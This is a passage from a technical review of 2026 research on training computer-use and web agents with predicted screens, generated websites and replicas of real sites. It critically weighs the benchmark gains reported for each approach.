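In one example, a real stopwatch screen has its Lap button near the left edge, at x = 149. The code model left the button out and put the remaining controls in the centre, so the agent clicked near x = 499. On a real account page, the switch the agent needed was at the far right, at x = 919. The predicted page had lost most of the settings and kept a profile area in the middle, and the agent clicked at x = 501.

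A click in the middle of such a page can be correct for that page, so GPT-5.4 would have had no reason to reject it, and fine-tuning taught the agent to repeat it. The agent seems to have learned to favour the centre in general, and it clicked there on real screenshots where the target was plainly somewhere else. The code model had trained on AndroidControl recordings, so unfamiliar apps can't explain its errors.

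The layouts may be simple partly because of the length of the code. A small model often fails to finish the longest pages even with room for 24,000 tokens, and an unfinished page may not display at all. The team therefore favoured training pages short enough for a small model to complete, which probably made simple screens more common in the data.

### Did planning transfer?

Xu and colleagues suggest that practising whole tasks improved the agent's planning, which helps on AndroidWorld because the benchmark scores finished tasks rather than single steps. Their explanation implies that planning carried over to real apps but pointing did not.

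A simpler explanation could reconcile the two results. The untrained agent's 40.1% matches its score in M3A, a harness that lists the elements on the screen by number, and the paper's prompts for AndroidWorld have the agent click an element by its number. If the fine-tuned agent also ran in M3A, the harness set the tap coordinates, so AndroidWorld did not test pointing and the agent's habit of aiming at x = 499 could not have lowered its score.

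Better planning could explain the gain, but the agent might instead have become better at recognising which button it needed, or at stopping once a task was done. The gain might also be luck.

The most direct test would be to run the agent on AndroidWorld before and after training, once with element numbers and once with coordinates. If the hypothesis is right, training should raise the score with element numbers and lower the score with coordinates. AndroidControl could provide more evidence, because action-type accuracy (click, scroll, type) doesn't depend on coordinates and should have risen if the agent had become better at deciding what to do next.

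Another useful control would be an agent fine-tuned on its own attempts in real apps, with GPT-5.4 filtering them in the same way. Training on its own successes can help an agent in any environment, so without this control we can't tell how much the predicted screens contributed. The team could also have left the coordinates out of the training loss, which would have removed the lesson about the centre but kept whatever the trajectories teach about planning.

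### State that no screenshot shows

Some errors in predicted screens would remain even if the model drew every layout perfectly. If an agent moves a file to another folder and returns to the home screen, nothing on the home screen shows where the file is. A model that predicts the next screen from only the current screen and an action lacks the information to predict whether the file should appear when the agent opens the folder. If the model leaves the file out, the agent could learn that moving files doesn't work.

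Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from cases like this in *The GUI Is Not the State*. They recorded 800 pairs of histories in real Android apps. Both histories in a pair end on the same screen and continue with the same action, but the results differ because of something the screen doesn't show: the location of a file, the contents of the clipboard, the order of a list or the time left on a timer.

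More training data can't solve this problem. Let P_A and P_B be the true probabilities of each next screen after the two histories. A model that sees only the screen and the action has to make one prediction q for both. If the histories occur with probabilities π_A and π_B, the lowest extra loss it can achieve is

min over q of [π_A · KL(P_A ‖ q) + π_B · KL(P_B ‖ q)] = JS(P_A, P_B),

where KL measures the penalty for predicting q when the truth is P, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only if P_A and P_B are the same. When the two histories are equally likely and never lead to the same screen, the unavoidable loss is exactly one bit.

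The team tested three world models, including Xu and colleagues' text model. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model predicted both outcomes correctly.

| Information given to the model | Code2World (HTML) | gWorld (HTML) | Xu and colleagues' text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full history as well | 15.6% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Hidden state estimated by a small trained model | 77.4% | 76.1% | 59.6% |
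| True hidden state | 86.5% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model with one input gives one answer. The second row is more informative because the history contained the missing facts, but the models mostly failed to use them. A 2-billion-parameter model trained specifically to track the state recovered most of the loss.

Liu and colleagues chose the pairs to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often hidden state matters in ordinary phone use. When they added their state tracker to an agent that used Code2World to compare actions on AndroidWorld, the success rate rose by only 2 to 2.6 points, which is two or three tasks. A simulated app made of code avoids the problem because the program stores the file's location.

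### Errors over several steps

Predicted phone screens also drift over a long trajectory, as simulated web pages do. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-CC*, measured this in two ways. In the first, they took 500 recorded phone trajectories, gave each world model the first screen, and then fed it the recorded actions one by one. The score is

S = L / T,

where T is the number of recorded actions and L is the number that the predicted screens support before one becomes impossible, for example because the button to be tapped is missing.

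The best system, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, scored 16.7 out of 100. The HTML model of Xu and colleagues scored 9.3, and their diffusion model scored 0.2. The HTML model's screens still scored 91 for being readable and usable, so a person glancing at these predictions, or a model judge checking single screens, could easily miss the problem.

This test is stricter than training would be. If the recording shows someone tapping a particular search result, a world model that predicts different but sensible results fails, even though an agent could have continued with the new ones. In the second test, GPT-5.5 instead acted as the agent and chose its own actions in the predicted apps on 200 tasks. The score was the share of each task's milestones that it reached in order. It scored 22.6% in the HTML model's apps. The highest score, 70.9%, came when GPT-5.5 also predicted the screens and could see earlier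 steps. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so that score may be too high.

Fu and colleagues examined 200 failed runs of GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 and identified the main cause of each. In 42%, the model lacked knowledge of how the app or Android behaves, such as what appears after a tap on a search bar. In 33%, a small early error grew as later predictions built on it. In the remaining 25%, the model failed to carry forward information such as a saved bookmark or which app was open. Giving the models a few earlier steps made the screens more consistent but often barely improved their progress through the recorded actions. Code2World's score, for example, rose from 9.1 to 9.5.

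One remedy is to have the model generate less from scratch. *AppDeltaWorld* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, stores HTML layouts of real pages from each app and a record of which actions lead from one kind of page to another. Its world model retrieves a layout that the current action can reach and edits it, and it rejects actions with no recorded result. Agents fine-tuned partly on the predicted screens improved from 10.2% to 14.1% on MobileGym and from 9.4% to 14.9% on MobileWorld, two phone benchmarks. However, only 28% of their training examples came from those screens. Another 23% came from OpenMobile, whose data had already raised the same base model to 17.4% on MobileWorld, so the gain can't be credited to the world model.

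### AutoGUIWorld: image generators that follow a plan

Predicted screens gave much better results on desktop computers. *AutoGUIWorld* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, produced 79,266 training steps for Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the Chrome browser without running any of the software.

Their system first picks an operating system, a visual style and a set of open windows, and GPT Image 2 draws the starting screenshot. A language model writes a task that fits the picture. A planner then lists all the actions in advance, with the visible change each should cause, and the image generator edits the screenshot step by step to match. For each click, a separate vision model finds the named target in the finished picture, and the target's centre becomes the training label. Finally, Gemini checks every step, and the team repairs or removes the faulty ones.

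The image generator's task is thus easier than that of the phone world models, because the planner has already described the result of each action, such as the dialog that opens after a click on "Export". By Gemini's count, about 3% of the desktop steps showed a change that didn't match the action. Among steps with a valid action and target, the rate was 0.7% for clicks but above 6% for typing, scrolling and dragging. In some typing errors, the image showed a different terminal command from the one the agent had entered.

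The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on these steps and tested it in real software.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Ubuntu) | 361 | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 154 | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 231 | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 143 | 14.0% | 32.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (pointing only) | 1,581 | 31.7% | 57.1% |

The gains on macOSWorld and ScienceBoard are nearly four times their standard errors, and those on OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena are about twice theirs. The scores come from the last checkpoint of one training run, so the team did not pick the checkpoint with the best scores.

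Pointing improved the most, the opposite of what happened to the phone agent. This is probably partly because the click labels came from a model that located the target in the picture, rather than from the clicks of the agent being trained. The screens were also more crowded. On all four platforms, interface elements covered more of the picture than in ScaleCUA, a collection of real screenshots. The comparison with the phone study isn't controlled, though, since the agent here was larger and the image generator much stronger. A classifier could tell generated screenshots from real ones almost perfectly, but it could also tell two collections of real screenshots apart nearly as well.

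Scores on Chrome tasks fell from 39.0% to 26.0% in OSWorld and from 11.2% to zero in Windows Agent Arena, even though Chrome supplied 44% of the training steps. Each benchmark has few Chrome tasks, so chance may explain part of this, but scores fell on both, which is a reason for caution about transfer to websites.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on about 350,000 steps from AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations on real computers. The model trained on their synthetic data scored higher on all four task benchmarks, with 32.2% against 16.8% on ScienceBoard. The comparison doesn't establish that generated steps are better than real ones, because the AgentNet agent ran with different settings, including written reasoning before each action.

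AutoGUIWorld's method avoids much of the drift because the agent never acts in the predicted world. The planner decides everything beforehand and nearly every trajectory ends in success, so the data, like UI-Simulator's, contain few failures to learn from. They can be used for imitation learning but not for reinforcement learning, since no environment responds to the agent's actions.

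## AutoWebWorld and InfiniteWeb: training on invented websites

Websites made of code keep hidden state reliably, unlike world models, but building test environments by hand is slow. OSWorld's 369 tasks took about 1,800 person-hours. In early 2026, two research groups had language models write whole websites instead and trained agents on them.

### A website as a finite state machine

*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the logic of a site first and then has a model write the pages. The logic is a finite state machine, a list of the states a system can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. Each state is a pair s = (p, σ), where p is the current page and σ, the page's signature, holds the values that matter there, such as the search text, the chosen filters or the contents of the cart.

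Every action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can happen, and an effect, which changes the signature. The next state is

- T(s, a) = s, if the precondition fails,
- T(s, a) = (p, σ′), if the action stays on the same page,
- T(s, a) = (p′, Init(p′) ⊕ Carry(σ′)), if it opens another page p′,

where σ′ is the signature after the effect, Init(p′) is the new page's default values, and Carry(σ′) is the values that the new page inherits. The same action in the same state always leads to the same result.

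Suppose a shop sells one T-shirt in one size, M. The site has two actions and three states: the product page with no size chosen (s₀), the product page with M chosen (s₁), and the cart page with the shirt in it (s₂).

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose M | None | Size becomes M |
| Add to cart | A size is set | The cart page opens and keeps the size |

The task is to put a size M T-shirt in the cart, so the goal test G(s) is 1 if the page is the cart and the size is M, and 0 otherwise. A search program starts at s₀, where "Add to cart" is blocked and the only move is "Choose M", which leads to s₁. From s₁, "Add to cart" leads to s₂, where G is 1. The path "Choose M, Add to cart" solves the task, and the program checked this by reading two variables, the page and the size.

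If the shop also sells size L, the machine has five states, two of which are carts. The search also finds the path to the cart with L, but G is 0 there, so it isn't a solution. A model judge given only the message "Added to cart" could easily accept that path.

The search is breadth-first, so it examines every state one action away before any state two actions away. The first path it finds to a goal is therefore one of the shortest.

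One instance of GPT-5.1 drafts the state machine, another checks it and a third revises it. The checks include whether every goal page can be reached from the start page, and whether a new search or filter sends the user back to the first page of results. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the website. It receives the name of a real site, such as GitHub or Walmart, as a style guide, and gives every button the identifier used in the state machine, so a script can find each button, replay each path in a browser and record the screenshots. Wu and colleagues discard any path with a step that fails.

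This procedure has some gaps. A replay exposes a missing or dead button but not a wrong price, because the clicks still work. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the user's instruction from the finished path, so a correct path can be paired with a vague instruction. The trajectories also contain no mistakes to recover from, though they contain some interruptions, since the state machines can include cookie banners and requests for the user's location.

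The method produced 29 sites with 875 pages, and 11,663 trajectories averaging 21.9 steps, for $447 in total. By Wu and colleagues' count, that is about 4 cents per trajectory, compared with 15 cents to a dollar in four collections from real websites. The state machines and sites cost $109. The largest expense, $272, was for using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out the reasoning behind each step.

### How AutoWebWorld's agents did on live websites

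Many of the 11,663 trajectories were different routes through the same task, so Wu and colleagues kept one per task. That left 1,215 trajectories with 12,585 steps. They added single-step examples in which the agent must locate a button, for a total of about 16,000 training steps.

The agent trained on recorded steps and never operated the websites. For each step it proposed eight answers, and a program gave each answer one point for the right type of action, one for a click inside the right element and one for the right output format. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of attempts, but in effect the agent learned to imitate the recordings, because the program gave lower scores to other sensible ways of doing the task.

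The main test was WebVoyager, with a limit of 15 actions per task and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Wu and colleagues used the nine of its 15 sites that were least likely to block the agent.

| Agent | Success rate on nine WebVoyager sites |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after training | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 27.4% |
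| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.5% |

Each figure is the average of nine site scores, which correspond to 353 tasks in total. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 18 of these tasks before training and 97 after it, a gain too large to be explained by chance. The claim that the agent outperforms every baseline is much weaker, because UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open agent built for operating interfaces, completed 94. Two runs at this level need to differ by about 23 tasks before chance is an unlikely explanation.

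The comparison with the large commercial models is also hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the training websites, scored slightly below a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on them, probably because the harness didn't suit it. The 15-action limit may also favour the trained agent, which learned from short solutions found by breadth-first search.

Nearly all the test sites were unseen. The exception was Coursera, a WebVoyager site that also gave one of the invented sites its name. Without Coursera, the trained agent completed 85 of 313 tasks and the untrained one 17, so the gain doesn't depend on the overlap. (*WebHarbor* (2026), a set of working copies of real sites, includes every site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web.) The gains varied by site. On the Cambridge Dictionary, where many tasks amount to looking up a word, the trained agent went from 7 of 43 tasks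 to 26. On Google Flights it went from 0 of 41 to 3, even though some of its training was on an invented Skyscanner.

Unlike the training data, which a program verified, the test results were judged by a model. If the judge is wrong about equally often for both agents, its errors would not explain a gain of 79 tasks, but they could explain a lead of three.

Wu and colleagues also trained the agent on smaller samples of the same data.

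| Training steps | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 17.6% | 7.3% |
| 1,024 | 19.1% | 7.9% |
| 16,253 | 27.4% | 14.0% |

They describe this as a clear scaling law and fit a polynomial to the points, but a good fit proves little because a cubic curve passes through any four points exactly. More than half of the gain on WebVoyager came with the first 256 steps. That is too few to teach an agent much about websites, so it may mostly have learned the output format and the list of actions. Quadrupling the data then added 1.5 points, or about five tasks. The last increase, to sixteen times as much, added 8.3 points on WebVoyager and 6.1 on Online-Mind2Web, so more data probably helps, at roughly 2 points per doubling on WebVoyager.

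Training also made the agent better at locating elements in crowded screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 23.2% to 27.5%. The browser provides the exact position of each button, so this agent trained on correct labels, unlike the phone agent that practised on predicted screens.

### InfiniteWeb: one plan, tests and borrowed designs

AutoWebWorld used its sites to record data. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let the agent act in its sites and rewarded it for results. This requires more of a site, because an exploring agent will press buttons that no script has tried.

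They give three reasons why a language model does badly when asked to build a whole website. Its pages don't fit together, its bugs accumulate over a long task, and its sites tend to look and work alike.

To make the pages fit together, the system writes a single specification before it writes any pages. Given a short description, such as "online bookstore website", GPT-5 writes 8 to 10 tasks that a user might do there. The system then uses these tasks to derive the kinds of data the site needs (products, carts, orders) and the functions that all pages will share. A function such as addToCart(productId, quantity) has the same name and takes the same inputs on the search page and the product page.

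To catch bugs, the system uses test-driven development, which means writing tests before or alongside the code. If the invented shop has products at $29.99 and $45.00, a test checks that a search for "under $50" returns exactly those two. When a test fails, GPT-5 gets the error and the relevant code and tries again, up to eight times. Only 1.5% of the sites still had a failing test at the end. When the team checked 100 tasks by hand, 95 were clear, possible to carry out and correctly scored.

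The tests cover only the features that the tasks need. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that bugs elsewhere don't affect learning, since agents stick to the parts of the site relevant to their tasks. That is less certain early in training, when an agent explores more.

To vary how its sites look, the system takes a screenshot of a real page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A vision-language model extracts the page's colours, fonts, spacing and button styles, and the system applies them to the new site. It invents the content and functions. Each finished site costs about $1.93.

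For each task, the system also writes a program that checks the result and gives partial credit. In a task to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter with weekly specials, the agent earns 0.35 for submitting the form with a valid address and the right option, 0.30 if the stored record matches, and 0.35 for the confirmation. Partial credit gives GRPO more tasks to learn from, because attempts at the same task get the same score less often. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B tried 4,000 tasks four times each, its attempts received different scores on 767 tasks with partial credit, compared with 174 when only complete success earned credit.

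The team then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks and compared it with a copy trained the same way on sites that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built using GPT-5. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Training | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond UI-TARS itself | 23.0% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| 200 InfiniteWeb tasks | 25.3% | 27.3% | – |
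| 400 InfiniteWeb tasks | 27.3% | 29.7% | – |
| 600 InfiniteWeb tasks | 28.7% | 31.4% | 10.3% |
| 600 tasks on Claude Code's sites | 23.7% | 25.2% | 5.1% |

The invented sites don't copy any of the test sites, though a design screenshot may have come from one. The OSWorld result is more solid than the Online-Mind2Web result because programs check it and the training sites included no desktop applications. The 6.9-point gain on OSWorld is about 25 tasks.

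On Online-Mind2Web and OSWorld, scores varied by about one point between runs, much less than the gains, which were also statistically significant in the team's tests. Those tests account for variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, but not for the choice of tasks and apps in the benchmark. The MobileWorld gain is only about eight tasks out of 201, and the team reports no run-to-run variation for it.

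OSWorld scores rose most in GIMP, an image editor, from 51.9% to 69.2%, and in Chrome, from 22.9% to 36.9%. (Training on the drawn screenshots of *AutoGUIWorld* had lowered Chrome scores.) Scores in LibreOffice's spreadsheet and presentation programs barely changed.

To find out what had transferred, the team looked at tasks that the original agent failed in every run and the trained agent completed in every run. The original agent often gave up early. When asked to switch the VS Code editor to Arabic, it scrolled through the list of languages once, concluded that Arabic wasn't visible and stopped after 5 steps. The trained agent tried typing the name, scrolling and starting over until it found the entry. When asked to install Spotify, the original agent stopped at the search results, while the trained agent clicked Install, entered the password and waited. These are selected successes, and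 the team doesn't say how many there were, but they suggest that the agent learned working habits more than facts about websites, which would also explain why practice on websites helped in an image editor.

When trained on Claude Code's sites, with the same number of tasks and the same training method, the same agent gained 0.7 points on live sites and on the desktop, and lost 1.3 on the phone. Practising on generated websites was therefore not enough by itself. The team attributes this to inconsistent pages and incomplete functions. Claude Code's sites were also smaller, averaging 4.9 pages against 12.6, so size may explain some of the difference.

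Each additional 200 tasks brought a smaller gain on OSWorld, of 2.8, 2.4 and then 1.7 points. The curve plots performance against the number of tasks, so it can't show whether new sites or new tasks on the same sites would help more.

### Broken links and impossible tasks

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (August 2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured how much faults in generated websites matter. They generated 500 sites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government, each with 15 to 30 pages, and found an average of 12.4 defects per site.

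To check whether each task was possible, they ran a search like AutoWebWorld's, which tries sequences of actions up to a maximum length and stops when one satisfies the task's program check. The search solved only 48.6% of the tasks. The rest were either impossible or needed more actions than the search allowed.

One of the impossible tasks was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 and place the order. The pages looked normal, but the mouse was $24.99 in the list and $34.99 on its own page. Clicking "Add to cart" changed the page without adding anything to the stored cart, and the cart page was missing. The task counted as complete only when the order's status was "placed", and no button could set that status.

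The repair system uses fixed rules to find dead links and invalid data, and four GPT-4 checkers to look for odd layouts, implausible content, contradictions between pages, and tasks that can't be finished. It first repairs the defects that others depend on. On the shopping site, it restored the cart page, set the price everywhere to the $24.99 in the database, and connected the two buttons to the stored data. Across all 500 sites, the share of feasible tasks rose to 94.8%.

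That figure could be too high because it comes from the same kind of search that guided the repairs. A second, separately written search program gave a share of 92.9%, and the researchers got 91.7% when they replayed a sample of tasks by hand.

A builder's own tests can miss many faults. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rebuild real websites and compared 229 of the builder's test reports with those of an independent checker. The checker found faults in 39 cases, at least 29 of which the builder had passed.

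The reward formula shows how such faults damage learning. At step k the agent of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues receives

rₖ = 1[task done] + 0.5 · (Ψ(sₖ₊₁) − Ψ(sₖ)) − 0.2 · εₖ − 0.01,

where Ψ is the share of the task's intermediate conditions that hold, εₖ is 1 if the site rejects an invalid change to its data, and 0.01 is a small charge for every step. The mouse task has five conditions, one of which is that the right mouse is in the stored cart. With equal weights, a working "Add to cart" button raises Ψ by 0.2, and the click earns 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09. On the broken site, the same correct click earns −0.01, exactly like a pointless one. If half the shops in the training data are broken in this way, adding to the cart looks about half as valuable as it is.

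To find out which defects do the most harm, the researchers put them back into repaired sites one type at a time and retrained the agent. Implausible content, such as a price of "TBD", was the most common defect in the original sites but did little damage. Missing submit buttons and forms that the agent couldn't reach were rarer but did the most damage. When the researchers left out the checker for impossible tasks, the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6%, and the agent's success rate on new synthetic sites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

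Zhang, Cheng and colleagues then tested agents on three benchmarks without further training. WebShop is a simulated shop, and MiniWoB++ consists of short exercises with web widgets. The third benchmark was a set of 180 WebArena tasks that an agent could do from the text of the page alone.

| Training sites | WebArena subset (180 tasks) | WebShop (500) | MiniWoB++ (560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
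| Repaired, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the repairs, although the researchers don't specify which reward the agent trained on unrepaired sites received. The repairs add about 8 points on WebShop and 10 on MiniWoB++, both roughly three times the standard error. On WebArena they add 2.3 points, or four tasks, which is well within chance. Even repairs and better rewards together add only 6.2 points there, or about 11 tasks. The paper's confidence intervals of 2.4 to 2.8 points either way look too narrow for a test of 180 tasks, where chance alone would give about 5 points either way.

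Programs scored all three benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks' sites were in the training set, two advantages that AutoWebWorld's test lacks. But all three benchmarks use stand-ins for real websites, and the agent did best on the one most like its training sites. The experiment doesn't show that repairs improve performance on live websites.

The agent was also unusually small, with fewer than 10 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It chose from a list of valid elements on each page instead of aiming clicks, and it learned about shopping almost entirely from these sites. A language model has already learned that a purchase ends with a checkout, so a broken shop might mislead it less. But the poor results from Claude Code's sites suggest that larger agents are also sensitive to site quality. Training a larger agent separately on the repaired and unrepaired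 versions of the same 500 sites, then testing it on live websites, would measure this sensitivity directly.

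## VeriEnv, Weblica and WebHarbor: training on copies of real websites

Builders of a replica website can check it against the original, which is impossible for an invented site. Researchers can also test an agent trained on replicas both on the real sites they copied and on sites they did not. Four projects from 2026 each produced hundreds or thousands of replicas. One of them also compared an agent trained on replicas with a near-identical agent trained on the live web.

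### VeriEnv: rebuilding a site from screenshots

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and rebuilds the service. The agent writes the pages, server logic and a database, then clicks through its copy in a browser and fixes whatever breaks. It also writes a small Python library that can query the database directly. Building one site takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing tasks.

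The library is used to produce the correct answers for training tasks. On a copy of apartments.com, one task is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. A language model writes the task together with a short program that uses the library to request the Columbus listings, sort them by price and keep the first. If the program runs, the task is possible, and the program's output (the name "Reed-Hill Apartments" and a price) becomes the correct answer. The agent in training has no access to the library and has to find the listing through the website's pages.

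Four graduate students checked a small sample and found that functions such as login, search and forms worked about 90% of the time and that 90% of the tasks were possible, but that the automatic check gave the right verdict on only 76%. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was that resetting the site's database changed its random contents, so the answer key no longer matched the site. These errors mostly reject correct answers, which wastes good trajectories but does not teach the agent anything false.

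The coding agent failed on 39 of 136 sites, often because it never produced a working start-up script, which left 97 for training. The team fine-tuned two small text-only models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the trajectories that passed the program checks. For the main test, it excluded training sites that overlapped with the benchmarks, so the scores below are for unseen websites.

| Base model | WebArena-Lite, before | After | Online-Mind2Web, before | After |
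|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.5% |

Llama's gains are more than three times their standard errors. Qwen's gains are about twice their standard errors, and its gain on WebArena-Lite is 10 tasks out of 165. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from a model judge and cover 220 of the 300 tasks, because the team left out sites that block agents.

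Llama did almost as well on Online-Mind2Web (24.1%) after training on a large merged collection of existing agent data. Chae and colleagues attribute that to overlap between the collection and the benchmark. On WebArena-Lite, where they see no overlap, Llama reached only 9.1% after training on the merged collection.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can master a particular site by practising on a copy of it. The team copied sites from WebArena, trained the agent only on the copies, and treated the originals as stand-ins for real services. Scores rose over successive rounds of training on all three sites examined, most clearly on the shop and the content management system. They also rose more than with PAE, an earlier method in which the agent practises on the original site but a model invents the tasks and judges the results. Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that the sim-to-real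 gap is much smaller on the web than in robotics, provided the copy reproduces the site's functions. WebArena is a favourable case for that claim because its sites are stable, have no bot checks and never change their layout.

The team also trained on different shares of the replicas. Scores on both benchmarks generally rose with more sites. But each site added about 50 tasks, so this experiment, like the one with *InfiniteWeb*, can't separate the effect of more sites from that of more tasks.

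### Weblica: recorded traffic and generated sites

To load a page, a browser sends the server dozens of requests and assembles the page from the responses. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, saves those responses and replays them later without contacting the real server. The result, Weblica-Cache, shows the agent the page exactly as it looked on the day of recording.

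Replaying a recorded site is difficult because a request seldom looks the same twice. A shop's search page might request "search?q=boots&time=0914" during the recording and "search?q=boots&time=1530" during playback, so a literal lookup finds no saved response. Weblica's pipeline plays each recording back once and matches the failed requests to their nearest recorded neighbours to find which parameters change between visits. It then generates rules for that site that remove those parameters, so both requests above become "search?q=boots". Finally, an agent repeats the task with the network disconnected, and the team keeps the site only if the agent still succeeds. About 15,600 sites and tasks passed.

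A recording holds only what the browser loaded, so a link that nobody followed during recording doesn't work. Recordings also don't suit tasks that change something on the server, such as placing an order. For those tasks, the team built Weblica-Synth, a collection of 2,810 sites written by Anthropic's Claude Code. Each site starts from a navigation skill such as picking a date, one of 1,160 site categories such as banking or yoga studios, and one of 961 visual styles. Without the categories and styles, the sites looked alike. The sites have no server, but the browser keeps a cart's contents for the length of a session.

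These generated sites do not copy particular originals, so they are closer to the invented sites of *InfiniteWeb* than to replicas. Their link to the real web is the list of skills that GPT-5.2 extracted from an agent's attempts at the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Online-Mind2Web is also one of the test benchmarks, so although the agents did not train on its tasks in this stage, they practised the kinds of operation it requires.

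Kar and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on 51,700 successful trajectories that a larger model had collected for tasks on live websites. They then applied reinforcement learning on the offline sites, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's 88% of the time. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores, averaged over three runs, after reinforcement learning on one type of site or the other.

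| Test | Untrained | Cached sites only | Generated sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop (live shopping) | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench (live, less common tasks) | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |

The right-hand column matches the scores the paper reports for its best model, so that model's reinforcement learning seems not to have used the cached sites. Mixing the two types did not improve scores further.

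Agents trained on generated sites scored 3 to 4 points higher than those trained on cached sites on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, well above the variation of about one point between runs. Cached sites led by 1.6 points on DeepShop, but scores there varied by about 1.7 points between runs. The list of skills may have contributed to the Online-Mind2Web result, but WebTailBench was not used to make that list. One plausible explanation is that an agent learns more from a site that responds to whatever it tries than from an exact copy of a real site that responds only along the recorded path, though Kar and colleagues did not test this.

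The smaller models also improved on Online-Mind2Web, from 13.3% to 24.1% at 2 billion parameters and from 23.2% to 35.2% at 4 billion. At every size, the full recipe did better than supervised fine-tuning alone, so the offline practice accounts for part of the gain. The rest came from the supervised stage, which drew on live websites, so this is not a clean case of zero-shot transfer.

The paper also gives much higher figures, up to 68.8% on Online-Mind2Web, but these count a task as done if any of eight attempts succeeds, so they are of limited use for judging how often a single attempt would succeed. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later used both kinds of Weblica site to train a single model for phones, desktops and the web. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web, level with the web specialist.

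### WebHarbor: replicas that people checked

The 153 replicas in *WebHarbor* cover every site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. They took 57 volunteers about five months to build. A coding agent first explores the real site in a browser and records its pages, links, forms and images. It then builds a working copy with its own database, attempts each target task on it, and adds any pages or forms it finds missing.

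People then check each copy against the original site. In a pilot of 26 sites built by coding agents, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. Reviewers usually needed two or three rounds per site, each lasting one to two hours. The construction rules also require at least five near misses per task, such as the right jacket in the wrong size, so that an agent can't succeed by clicking the only plausible result.

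Logins and lasting state set these replicas apart. Each site has fictional customers with addresses, saved items and past orders, and about a third of the 3,518 tasks require the agent to sign in. One Airbnb task requires the agent to log in, compare two cabins on a wishlist, book the first for two guests and report the confirmation code. The booking stays in the database until a reset, which takes about seven seconds.

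The team trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on 2,288 tasks from 123 of the sites. A fair comparison required an agent trained the same way on the live web.

### Replicas against the live web

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of live training tasks, with 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. It combines tasks from ten existing collections, and GPT-4o listed the facts that a correct answer to each task must contain. One task asks for a concert by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition and has nine such facts, in three groups. GPT-4o turned subsets of those groups into five easier tasks, so an agent that can't yet complete the full task can earn a reward for part of it. About half of the tasks come from 20 websites, and the other sites have very few tasks each.

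WebGym's test gives unusually good evidence about unseen websites, because each of its 1,167 tasks comes from a different site and none of those sites appears in training. Reinforcement learning on WebGym raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 26.2% to 42.9%. Since no two test tasks share a site, the standard error of about 1.4 points needs no correction for clustering by site. None of the replica projects tested on nearly as many sites.

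Yang, Wu and colleagues (*OpenWebRL*, 2026) trained the live-web agent that the WebHarbor team used for comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 412 demonstrations by a larger model, then ran reinforcement learning on about 2,200 WebGym tasks with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The WebHarbor team used the same fine-tuned starting agent, algorithm, harness and judge, but replaced the live-website tasks with tasks on replica sites.

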